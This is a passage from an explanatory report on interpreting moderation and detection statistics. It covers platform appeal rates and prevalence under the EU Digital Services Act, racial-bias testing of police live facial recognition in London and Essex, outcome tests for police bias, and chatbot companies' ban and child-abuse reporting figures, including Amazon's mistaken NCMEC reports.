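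A reversal in an internal appeal is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the platform is judging itself. It can lower O ÷ A by rejecting more appeals, and O ÷ N by making the appeal form hard to find, without improving any of its original decisions. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, and the template has separate lines for these cases and for how often the platform complied. These bodies' verdicts are better evidence, but few people go that far, and the bodies need the platform's help. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025) reports that one of them, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, complained about a lack of cooperation, especially from YouTube.

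Appeals mostly concern content that a platform acted against, so they reveal little about what it missed. The exceptions are complaints from people who reported a post that the platform then left up, and the template counts these separately.

### Meta's removals in late 2024

Overturn rates can still help show when something has changed. Davy reports that in late 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, roughly doubled its actions against adult nudity and sexual activity in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that Meta was wrongly blocking at least somewhat more content than before.

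That follows if Meta's reversals were mostly right and its handling of appeals did not become more generous. But the error rate may have barely changed. O ÷ A more than doubled, while O ÷ N rose only slightly because O and N grew by similar factors. Twice as many removals at the same error rate would produce twice as many mistakes. It would also be odd for appeals to stay level when removals double, unless the extra removals affected people who seldom appeal, such as the owners of spam accounts. Davy therefore does not treat the figures as a measure of precision.

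### Asking for judgements instead of counts

Davy also complains more broadly that the DSA mostly requires platforms to report operational counts, not to judge whether their decisions were correct. The one exception is the "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation, and Davy considers the information platforms have supplied so far essentially meaningless. The implied base rates in the harmonised reports, which range from 1% to 96%, support his view.

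Crime statisticians have a similar problem with unreported offences and have to rely on victim surveys. Platforms are better placed because they hold all the content. They could draw 1,000 removals at random and have trained reviewers judge each one without knowing the basis for the first decision. If 900 were right, precision would be 90%, give or take about two percentage points. A random sample of posts still online would give an estimate of missed cases, as in the hospital studies, and the two samples together would give recall. Davy connects precision to users' freedom of expression and recall to their safety, so publishing both would show how a platform balances expression against safety.

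He traces the choice of metrics to the Commission's 2020 public consultation. A questionnaire asked companies that already published voluntary reports what those reports covered, and its answer options closely resemble the list of metrics that became law. Facebook and other companies suggested choosing the metrics another way.

The idea of publishing precision and recall is older than the DSA. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook to assess its reports told the company to publish both measures for human and automated decisions. They also wanted it to publish reversal rates, but not as the only measure of accuracy. According to Davy, Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures.

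Two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a photograph is art or pornography, or whether a bitter joke is harassment, and there may be no correct answer for the software to match. But a company can still measure how often reviewers disagree. Suppose two reviewers independently judge 1,000 removed posts. They agree that 850 broke the rules and that 70 did not, and they disagree about the other 80. Precision is then between 85% and 93%. The width of that range is worth publishing because it shows how ambiguous the rules are.

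Companies use such measures themselves despite their ambiguity. Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist at the design company Canva, says they are critical to internal decisions, including at Google and Facebook. Microsoft says its search engine Bing tracks precision, recall, and "under blocking and over blocking" for its content filters.

Under the DSA, Google Maps published an estimate of its automated moderation system's accuracy, based on a random sample of all user contributions in the first half of 2025. The system's decisions matched those of human reviewers in 88% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 92%. Google explained the method and the margin of error, which is more than most platforms do. But it published only accuracy, which is hard to interpret without precision or recall. If fewer than 12% of contributions broke the rules, a system that approved everything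 would have been more accurate.

Davy's criticism that Meta publishes no estimate of its precision is now partly out of date. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave one for the first time, estimating that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct worldwide. Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced, using total volume as the denominator, as London's police did when they counted false alerts per face. Users produced hundreds of billions of items in the quarter. If they produced 200 billion, 0.1% would be 200 million wrong removals, though the actual number could be much lower because Meta gave only an upper limit.

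These precision figures are lower than the 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram in Meta's DSA summaries. Both sets can be right, because the DSA figures cover automated moderation in the EU. But the difference affects estimates of harm. Instagram took 56 million own-initiative measures in the EU in six months. At 97% precision, about 1.7 million of them would be mistakes, and at 87%, about 7.3 million.

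Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported that the company's mistake rate stayed the same in the next quarter, apart from a bug that briefly more than doubled false positives. The report doesn't say how many posts the bug affected or whether Meta restored them. A quarterly average can hide a bad week, so a user whose posts were removed that week would learn more from weekly counts.

### The share of views that go to forbidden content

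Platforms use "prevalence" to mean the share of content, usually weighted by views, that breaks their rules. YouTube calls its version the violative view rate. To estimate it, Google takes a random sample of views, has reviewers watch the videos, and calculates the share of those views that went to videos that broke the rules, excluding spam. The estimate was 0.10% to 0.12% in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.14% to 0.15% in the second.

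Measuring such a small share precisely requires a large sample. If the second range is a 95% confidence interval, a simple random sample would need more than two million views. A platform can use fewer by sampling risky-looking videos more heavily, as a hospital can do with patients just below the alert threshold.

Prevalence is the share of views that go to forbidden videos, and it can differ greatly from the share of uploads that are forbidden. If moderators remove 100 forbidden videos from 10,000 uploads after 10 views each, and the other videos get 1,000 views each, forbidden videos are 1% of uploads but receive only about 0.01% of views. If moderators miss one of the 100 and it reaches 100,000 views, prevalence rises to about 1%, even though they remove the other 99 as quickly as before. Prevalence measures how much forbidden material people see, which matters more to most viewers than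 the number of uploads, and it is lower when a platform removes videos before they spread.

A video that incites a few dozen people to violence barely affects prevalence. Google calls the rate a good indication of how well its automated systems protect users, but because it covers only what people watched, it doesn't distinguish between good software and users who rarely post anything forbidden. It also excludes innocent videos that the software removed. A platform could push prevalence close to zero by deleting everything doubtful, so the figure should always appear next to precision.

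Prevalence can change when a platform changes its rules, even if people post the same things, because a video that was once allowed may now count as a violation. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on online gambling, introduced late in the first quarter of 2025, slightly increased the violative view rate. Those rules may explain some of the rise in the second quarter.

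Prevalence figures also depend on how reviewers label the sample. On Instagram, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose by roughly half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this to better training for reviewers and changes to how they work. If that is right, the earlier figures were too low. To separate a real trend from a change in labelling, a platform can have the newly trained reviewers relabel part of the previous quarter's sample and publish both results.

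Meta said in March 2026 that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. AI could label far more views than people can, which would narrow the margin of error. But if the model that labels the sample has the same weaknesses as the one that moderates the platform, both will miss the same posts, and prevalence will look lower than it is. Human reviewers would need to check a random sample of the labels, including those for posts the model classified as harmless.

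## Comparing groups without being misled

The rates in a funnel are averages over everyone the system processed, and a good average can hide a group that suffers most of the mistakes. Live facial recognition in London may be an example. The cameras wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, and eight of them were Black. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told the BBC that this was "disturbing". The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and that "any demographic imbalances observed are not statistically significant". Whether the imbalance is significant depends on how many of the scanned faces belonged to Black people, and neither side gave that number.

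### A denominator for each group

Eight out of ten is the share of false alerts that involved Black people, which does not measure anyone's risk. If 80% of the crowd had been Black, a system that treated everyone equally would have produced about the same share. If 10% had been Black, a Black passer-by would have been 36 times as likely as anyone else to be falsely flagged. Analysts therefore have to divide each group's errors by that group's own total, and the right total changes from one stage of the funnel to the next.

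| Stage | Rate to calculate for each group | What a gap between groups could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Processed | Faces scanned ÷ people in the group who live in or visit the city | Police put cameras where one group spends more time |
| Wrongly flagged | False alerts ÷ faces of people not on the watchlist | The software confuses one group's faces more often, or the watchlist has more faces like theirs |
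| Rightly flagged | Correct alerts ÷ passes by people on the watchlist | The software finds one group's wanted people more often |
| Acted on | Stops ÷ alerts | Officers trust alerts about one group more |
| Confirmed | Arrests ÷ stops | Officers stop one group on weaker grounds, or the groups are on the list for different reasons |

Police already record alerts, stops and arrests, so they could add ethnicity to those records. The crowd is harder to count by ethnicity because the system deletes the biometric data of people who match nobody. Researchers often use the resident population instead, which can mislead. Garbett counts 36.7 deployments per 100,000 residents in Westminster since 2020 and 0.26 in Barnet, but many of the people on Westminster's shopping streets are visitors.

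The gap between two groups' error rates can also look small or large depending on whether it is given as a difference or a ratio. Essex Police use facial recognition software from Corsight, an Israeli company. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's account of how the technology affects different groups, cites American test results from the supplier. The false match rate was 0.0011 for Black women and 0.0005 for White women. The assessment presents the difference, six in 10,000, as a sign of fairness, but the software confused Black women with someone else 2.2 times as often. The difference between two tiny rates is always tiny, so an operator should publish the ratio too. These figures also need caution because, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the American standards agency credited with the tests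 holds no information to support the accuracy figures that Corsight has cited.

### Could chance explain eight in ten?

Suppose that every face has the same chance of causing a false alert. Each false alert is then like a random draw from the crowd. If a share s of the faces belong to Black people, the chance that exactly k of ten false alerts concern Black people is:

(number of ways to choose k from 10) × s^k × (1 − s)^(10 − k)

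Adding the results for k = 8, 9 and 10 gives the chance of an imbalance at least as large as London's.

| Black share of faces scanned | Chance of eight or more in ten | Implied risk per face, compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.008% | 16 times |
| 30% | 0.2% | 9 times |
| 40% | 1.2% | 6 times |
| 50% | 5.5% | 4 times |
| 60% | 17% | 2.7 times |

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. The Met's statement would hold on this calculation only if Black people made up at least 49% of the faces. A two-sided test, which also counts equally extreme results in the other direction, lowers that threshold to about 44%.

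The statement that the BBC and Garbett quote does not name a test or give the Black share of the faces scanned, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. The Met may not have that figure. Population data suggest that the share was below 44%. A London Assembly press release lists 2024 deployment areas with large Black populations: Thornton Heath at 40%, Northumberland Park at 36% and Deptford High Street at 34%. By Garbett's count, 86 of the 231 deployments in 2025 were in wards where the White share of residents was above the London average. If the crowds resembled the residents, chance is a poor explanation for the eight in ten. The crowds may have differed, but the Met could check by having observers record the apparent ethnicity of a random sample of passers-by at each deployment.

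The Met's point about the small sample is correct, but a small sample is also bad at detecting real differences. Suppose 40% of the faces belong to Black people, and each is twice as likely as any other to trigger a false alert. With ten false alerts, the test would detect this difference only about one time in eight, because at least eight of the ten would have to involve Black people for the result to be significant. Adding the 17 false alerts in the Met's 2026 log would raise the chance of detection to about one half, so the force should publish the ethnicity of the people involved and combine the years' data.

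Even a significant imbalance in false alerts could come from the watchlist rather than the software. A false alert happens when a passer-by resembles somebody on the list. If people mostly resemble others of their own ethnic group, doubling the number of Black faces on the list would roughly double the risk for Black passers-by, even with the same software. Separating the effect of the software from that of the watchlist requires a controlled test.

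### Two tests of the same software

Essex Police commissioned two such tests. In February 2025, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of Cambridge University had 188 paid actors walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, at a threshold of 55, the software found 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. The software correctly identified Black participants significantly more often than others. Jennings estimates that if 100 Black and 100 White people on the watchlist passed the camera, it would find about ten more of the Black people.

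The test also produced six false matches, four of them involving Black people. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* reports that Black participants accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations, or 23.8%. By the same calculation as for London, the probability of four or more of the six false matches involving Black people by chance is about 3%. The researchers considered chance alone an unlikely explanation but called the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

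That caution is sensible, because each actor supplied an average of about twelve observations. Someone who resembles a face on the list may trigger false matches on several walks, and three false matches from one person are much weaker evidence than three from different people. Wilding and Booth write in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that six people were misidentified, while the passage Briefly quotes refers to six identifications. The 3% figure holds only if there were six different people.

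The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes the second test. The laboratory ran the software on video from 2022 of 401 volunteers and actors, each walking about ten times past police cameras in London and Cardiff. It used a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White faces, so an unbalanced list could not explain any difference in false alerts.

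| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 401 |
| Recall at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Recall for Black compared with White people | About 10 points higher | 90.8% against 87.6% |
| Verdict on the difference in recall | Significant | Not significant |
| False matches | 6, four involving Black people | 7 at threshold 55, from two Black people and one Asian person |

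The large gap in overall recall may come from the test conditions. The laboratory's watchlist used photographs of the participants from the same day as their walks, whereas a wanted person's photograph may be years old. The weather was also sunny, and the organisers had told people not to look down at their phones. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the committee, which advises public services in Essex, told the force not to ignore either study and to ask both teams together why their results differed.

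### Why one team found significance and the other did not

The simplest reason is that the Cambridge gap was three times as large, but the methods may also have mattered. The laboratory calculated recall for each participant and compared the group averages, so its sample size was the number of people. If the Cambridge team treated all 2,251 observations as separate evidence, it would have been too likely to get a significant result, because repeated walks by the same person mostly provide evidence about one face.

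The choice of comparison also matters. The laboratory tested whether recall varied across six groups defined by ethnicity and gender, and found that chance would produce at least as much variation as it observed 15% of the time. Black men had the highest recall, 94.3%, and White men the lowest, 86.5%. Using the laboratory's published margins of error for those two groups alone, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance is about 0.2%. Because those groups were chosen as the most extreme after seeing the results, that probability needs to be multiplied by 15, the number of possible pairs, which gives roughly 3%. The data therefore contain some evidence of a difference, which the laboratory's overall test was not well suited to finding. Some of that difference may come from the setting, since more Black participants attended on the day with the best recall.

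False alerts follow a clearer pattern, which emerges when the laboratory's results at several thresholds stand side by side.

| Threshold | Recall, Black | Recall, White | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97.4% | 94.2% | 6.98% | 0.30% |
| 45 | 96% | 92% | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 93% | 90% | 1.71% | 0% |
| 55 | 90.8% | 87.6% | 0.54% | 0% |
| 60 | 88% | 85% | 0.18% | 0% |

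The rates are high because the watchlist was about 90 times as long as a typical one in Essex, which helped produce enough errors to study. The Black rate is higher in every row. The laboratory found the variation significant at thresholds of 50 and below, but not at 55. False alerts fell from 21 at 50 to 7 at 55, and the laboratory notes that seven are too few to reveal a difference. So the result at 55 doesn't show that the groups face equal risk.

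The laboratory also uses "equitable" in a special sense when it calls the software equitable at a threshold of 55. Under its rule, a system fails only if a difference between groups is statistically significant and also matters to the people affected. For false alerts, it uses the College of Policing's suggested limit of one per 1,000 faces. At a threshold of 50, Black women, the worst-affected group, would have a false alert rate of about 1 in 370 with a watchlist of 18,000 and 1 in 3,700 with a list of 1,800. The laboratory calls the first inequitable and the second equitable, although the ratio between the groups is the same. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a harm is large enough to act on, but a system it calls equitable can still have unequal error rates.

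*Live Facial Recognition*, Essex Police's summary of the two studies, states that neither found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That claim is too strong, because the Cambridge team thought the imbalance it found was unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the laboratory found a significant difference at lower thresholds.

### The pause and the threshold

Essex Police last used the cameras on 26 August 2025 before pausing. The public learned of the pause the following March from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. The force's documents give different reasons for the pause. Its summary says it paused after receiving the Cambridge study. Jennings says it paused after three false alerts in nine days, but also lists the pause among the responses to the Cambridge study.

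On its web page, Essex Police attributes all four false alerts it has recorded to poor-quality watchlist images. Jennings's account contradicts this, because the photograph behind the last alert was well above the recommended file size, but it showed a missing child in profile. The match scored 75, whereas the laboratory's test produced no false alert above 61. For the same 76 deployments, the web page gives 108,000 faces and Jennings gives 2,586,230. Using the smaller count would make the false alert rate 24 times as high. Neither document gives the ethnicity of the people wrongly flagged.

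The threshold stayed at 55, where it had been since 2024, although the Cambridge team had suggested lowering it. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, recommended keeping it between 50 and 55. He thought a move to 51 might not be worthwhile because it would add 1.7% to identifications but 0.23% to false alarms. The 0.23% figure can only come from the watchlist of 180,000, since the total false alarm rate at 50 is just 0.05% with a list a tenth as long. With Essex's lists of about 2,000, a move to 51 would add roughly one false alarm per 39,000 faces, far fewer than at the rate Taylor cited.

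Corsight says it has since changed the software to reduce the disparity, so the two studies may not describe the version now in use. The force resumed deployments in 2026. Biometric Update reports 353,000 attempted matches, 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches in the first 22 deployments. The counts the force publishes for each deployment have no breakdown by ethnicity.

### When finding more people is a harm

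Patients benefit when software detects sepsis more often in their group, but a correct match on a police watchlist often ends in arrest. Wanted people from a group with higher recall are therefore more likely to be caught than equally wanted people from other groups. Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender's chances of being identified by the Essex cameras "are greater if you're Black", and that this warranted further investigation. The disparity can also grow over time, because an arrest gives the police a newer photograph for future watchlists.

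The opposing view is that the system exists to find wanted people. After winning in the High Court, Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said in the Metropolitan Police statement that the technology was taking people wanted for rape, domestic abuse and child sexual offences off the streets. Nobody has a right to escape a warrant, and a victim gains nothing if the police miss a Black suspect in order to equalise the miss rates for Black and White suspects. On this view, the system wrongs the victims of the suspects it misses, and the remedy is to raise recall for everyone else.

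The main disagreement is over whether police should keep using the cameras until that remedy is achieved, since few critics would object to the remedy itself. Those who put victims first will accept unequal recall in the meantime, on the grounds that each additional arrest is justified. Those who object judge the whole system, including where police send the vans and whom they put on the watchlist. If police already scan one group more, higher recall for that group widens the difference. A force should also publish recall separately for people it wants to arrest and people it wants to protect, because higher recall benefits the second group. Essex's watchlists, for example, can include missing people at risk of harm.

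Essex Police suggest that lowering the threshold could reduce bias in correct identifications, but it might leave much of that bias in place and make the inequality in false alerts worse. In the laboratory's data, the gap in correct identifications between Black and White people stayed at three or four points as the threshold fell from 60 to 40, though the gap between Black and White men narrowed from nine points to under five. False alerts rose far more for Black people than for White people.

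### The outcome test

The force has also checked the results of its past deployments and reports no disparity after an alert, an intervention or an arrest, but it gives no figures. This check resembles the outcome test, a common way to look for bias in police searches. If officers search one group on weaker evidence, those searches should find contraband less often, so a lower hit rate (the share of searches that find something) is a sign of bias against that group. The test is popular because it requires only records of searches and their results, and no count of the people the police did not search.

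Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain why outcome tests can fail. Bias affects how suspicious someone must be before officers search them, but the hit rate averages over everyone searched, including people far above that threshold. Hit rates can therefore differ between groups held to the same threshold, or match when the thresholds differ.

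An invented example shows both errors. Police stop 1,000 drivers from each of two groups, and 600 in each group have an 8% chance of carrying contraband. Of the other 400 in group A, 300 have a 30% chance and 100 have a 70% chance. In group B, 100 have a 30% chance and 300 have a 70% chance. A fair rule would be to search everyone with a chance of at least 30%. The last column shows what happens if officers also search 250 of the low-risk drivers in group B but none in group A.

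| | Group A, fair rule | Group B, fair rule | Group B, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers stopped | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Searched | 400 | 400 | 650 |
| Found with contraband | 160 | 240 | 260 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Innocent drivers searched | 240 | 160 | 390 |
| Share of innocent drivers searched | 30% | 22% | 55% |

Under the fair rule, the hit rates are 40% for group A and 60% for group B, so the outcome test wrongly indicates bias against group A. When officers treat group B unfairly, both hit rates are 40% and the test detects no bias. Comparing the share of innocent drivers searched reveals the unfair treatment, but that share also differs between the groups under the fair rule, at 30% and 22%. No rate in the table is equal across the groups when the rule is fair and unequal when it is unfair.

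Simoiu and colleagues developed an alternative to the outcome test that estimates both the distribution of risk in each group and the level of suspicion at which officers search. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test can mislead in practice as well as in theory. Their method depends on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions, which search data alone cannot fully confirm.

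An AI system records a score for each alert, which makes borderline cases easier to examine. A force could take the alerts scoring just above the threshold, say from 55 to 60, and compare how often they were correct for each group. If they were correct less often for Black people, the same score would be weaker evidence against a Black person. One force would have too few of these alerts, but several using the same software could combine theirs.

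Arrests are a riskier measure. An alert for a court warrant usually leads to an arrest, while an alert for someone under supervision may end in a short conversation. If the groups are on the watchlist for different reasons, their arrest rates will differ even if the software and the officers treat everyone alike.

### Records that begin with a stop

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, point out that police records usually omit the people whom officers saw and chose not to investigate. If officers need less suspicion to stop members of one group, that group's records contain more people who had done little to attract attention, so comparisons of how officers treat people after a stop are between unlike groups. This problem would remain even if police perfectly recorded everything that happened after a stop. As with the selective labels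 problem in courts and hospitals, an earlier decision determines who appears in the data.

This can hide bias. Suppose, in the same example, that the records begin with the search and that officers handcuff people from group B more readily at the same level of risk. At 30% risk, they handcuff 40% of group A and 50% of group B. At 70% risk, they handcuff 60% and 70%. They also handcuff 10% of the 250 low-risk drivers in group B whom they should not have searched. In total, that is 180 of the 400 people searched in group A, or 45%, and 285 of the 650 in group B, or 44%. Officers treat group B worse at both levels of risk where the groups can be compared, but the records make it look as if they treat it slightly better, because the low-risk drivers pull down its average.

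Knox and colleagues show that analyses of this kind can severely underestimate racial bias or miss it entirely. Without strong assumptions, we can use the records to estimate only a range for the bias, just as we can estimate only a range for precision when some gunshot alerts are unresolved.

Live facial recognition has one advantage here, because the software processes every face before an officer decides whom to approach. Its log could therefore include the people officers did not approach, such as the four of London's ten who were wrongly flagged but not stopped. But police first choose where to put the cameras and whom to include on the watchlist, and an alert log cannot reveal bias in either choice.

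The arrest rate per alert cannot reveal unequal recall either. Suppose a camera finds 60 of the 100 wanted Black people who pass it and 50 of the 100 wanted White people. If officers arrest half of those found in each group, the arrest rate per alert is 50% for both. Essex Police now plan to review alerts, interventions and outcomes by age, gender and ethnicity every quarter, but that review would show no disparity in this case. To detect the difference in recall, the force would have to repeat the test with known faces whenever Corsight changes the software. It would also need the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, which it does not routinely collect.

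## Reading chatbot companies' figures on bans, reports and incidents

Chatbot companies also decide whom to report to the police, but they scan private conversations instead of faces in the street. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does this. Software looks for signs of trouble using classifiers, blocklists and comparisons with known illegal images. Trained staff review the flagged material in context, then dismiss the case, ban the user or refer it for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if there seems to be an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. Users can appeal against a ban. These stages closely match a deployment funnel, but the post gives no count for any of them.

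The table shows which worldwide counts appear on OpenAI's main transparency page and on that of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

| Stage | What a chatbot company could count | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed | Conversations and accounts scanned | No | No |
| Flagged | Automated flags | No | No |
| Reviewed | Flags that staff read | No | No |
| Acted on | Warnings and bans | Bans only | No |
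| Acted on | Reports of child abuse material | Yes | Yes |
| Acted on | Threats referred to the police | No | No |
| Confirmed | Flags that later evidence showed to be right or wrong | No | No |
| Appealed | Appeals against bans | Yes | No |
| Corrected | Bans reversed | Yes | No |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* also lists government requests for user data received in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests. The authorities made these requests, so the figure does not measure how often OpenAI alerted them.

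Both companies also file reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which fill some of the gaps for European users. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one item can count several times, because removing it and closing the account are separate actions. It also explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension total includes people who never lost access. OpenAI calculates a category's median response time by taking the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory contains. If 10,000 notices in one subcategory took an hour and five notices in each of two others took 100 hours, the category's median would be 100 hours. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its chatbot.

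Google publishes the number of child abuse reports it makes, but not the share that involve AI, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The table adds the two previous half-years (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2025) and the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026, July update).

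| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals ÷ bans | Reversals ÷ appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 0.14% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 0.14% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 0.12% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 0.37% | 10.6% |

As with removed posts, neither percentage is an error rate, because nobody knows what share of wrongly banned users appeal. If one in ten appealed in late 2025, and Anthropic decided their appeals correctly, about 17,000 bans (1.2%) were wrong. If only one in a hundred appealed, about 170,000 (12%) were wrong.

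In the 2026 figures, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, so banned users were about as likely to appeal as before, but reversals rose about 25-fold. The simplest explanation is that a larger share of the bans was wrong. Staff may instead have become more lenient, or a single faulty rule may have banned thousands of people whom Anthropic later reinstated together. Anthropic does not explain the change on its page. Monthly figures would help distinguish these explanations, since a faulty rule would probably show up as a spike. If the reversals were correct, at least 42,000 bans were mistakes, though some may date from before January.

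The ban figures also come without the total number of accounts. A company that closes 11.4 million accounts out of 50 million has a very different problem from one that closes the same number out of a billion. The number of accounts banned can also be much higher than the number of people banned, because one spammer can open thousands of accounts.

The figures also omit the reasons for the bans. Until mid-2025, Anthropic's page linked bans to its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. Since January 2026, it has also mentioned the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. Someone who signs up from a country where Claude isn't available may therefore count the same as someone who tries to plan an attack. The new wording may only describe what Anthropic was already doing, but if the company began to count new kinds of ban, its earlier and later figures don't measure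 the same thing.

None of the figures measures how much abuse the software missed. A hospital can estimate its missed cases by examining a random sample of patients who had no alert, which does them little harm, but a chatbot company would have to read the private conversations of people it has no reason to suspect. It could avoid most of that intrusion by having testers open accounts and break the rules in agreed ways, but the result would apply only to the kinds of abuse the testers thought of.

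### Child abuse reports and what they count

American law requires companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC adds what information it can and makes the reports available to police in the country concerned. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, 77% of them about users outside the United States.

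| Company and period | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | – | 421 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | – | 613 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | – | 5,005 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 15,079 | – |

OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, but the pieces of content in them rose only 23-fold, so the number of reports overstates the growth in material. The average report contained more than three pieces of content in 2024 and just under one a year later. Either OpenAI began to divide material into more reports or it was dealing with a different kind of case. Over the following year, both counts rose by 69%.

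The figure of 126,597 is not a count of offenders or victims either, because OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or image and files supplementary reports when it learns more about a serious case. The total also grows if more people use ChatGPT, more of them upload pictures, or the software gets better at recognising illegal ones. According to Briefly, the content includes requests for abuse material as well as uploads, so some items do not depict any child.

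Many of the images that companies send to NCMEC are old. In 2025, fewer than half of the images and only 28% of the videos were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in NCMEC's files more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Each new upload prolongs the harm to that child and may be a crime, but it isn't evidence of new abuse.

A fall in reports can be just as misleading. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives a worldwide total of 35.9 million reports in 2023 and 19.9 million in 2024. NCMEC attributes part of that drop to messaging services adopting end-to-end encryption, which prevents them from scanning messages.

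Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports in 2026, so its last figure cannot be compared with the earlier ones. The new format has the advantage of separating the ways material was found. Of the 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of known images. A machine-learning classifier that looks for new material led to 2,018, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or imminent danger to a child. The remaining 254 reports have no category.

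The breakdown also suggests that classifiers do not explain most of the eightfold rise in Anthropic's count during 2025, although its page first mentioned them at about the same time. Classifiers produced only 13% of the reports in 2026, so they could account for most of the rise only if their share was much larger in 2025.

### Amazon's million mistaken reports

In July 2025, *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related abuse material in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Its headline said AI-generated images were flooding the internet, but 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and none of those concerned an AI-generated image.

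Amazon had found the material in public web data that it was checking before using it to train AI models. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains how the misunderstanding arose. NCMEC's form has a single checkbox for generative AI, which companies tick when a user creates an illegal image, when a user asks for one in words, or when an old photograph turns up in training data. Amazon's reports contained so little else that readers could not tell which of these had happened. The misreading was repeated in a press release for a Senate bill and lasted six months, until Bloomberg investigated in January 2026.

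Amazon then said it had deliberately set a loose threshold. It later had people review the flags, and it gives the result for all of 2025.

| Amazon's training data, 2025 | Count |
|---|---|
| Items scanned | "Billions" |
| Flagged and reported | 1,098,047 |
| Confirmed as abuse material | 4,376 |
| Retracted as false | 1,093,671 |

Precision was 0.4%, or one correct report in 251. If "billions" means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged at most about one in every 1,800 harmless items. By Bayes' rule, precision was low despite this low error rate because illegal items were so rare.

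Google also uses hash matching, and its reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 flags from its messaging services in the EU in 2024, a precision of 99.5%. Readers therefore cannot infer precision from the name of the method, and Anthropic's page does not give a precision for its 12,614 hash-matching reports.

A loose threshold was reasonable for cleaning the training data, because discarding a million harmless pictures out of billions does almost no harm, while leaving in even one illegal picture is serious. The loose threshold became a problem when Amazon also sent all the flags to NCMEC.

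The two organisations blame each other for the lack of detail. Fallon McNulty, who runs the tipline, said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that the surge made Amazon "really an outlier" and that its reports contained almost no information about where the material came from. Amazon replied in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable. Both statements can be true, but Amazon's warning was about missing details and did not tell NCMEC that nearly all the reports would be wrong. Pfefferkorn writes that NCMEC learned of the false positives only in January 2026.

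NCMEC's published total for 2025 is 1.5 million AI-related reports, of which it attributes 1.1 million to Amazon. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides most of the rest by what happened:

- 145,000 reports of people using AI to "engage or alter" an illegal file, with no text prompt included
- 133,000 with too little information to tell how anyone had used AI
- 30,000 of people uploading a file and trying to generate abuse material from it with a prompt
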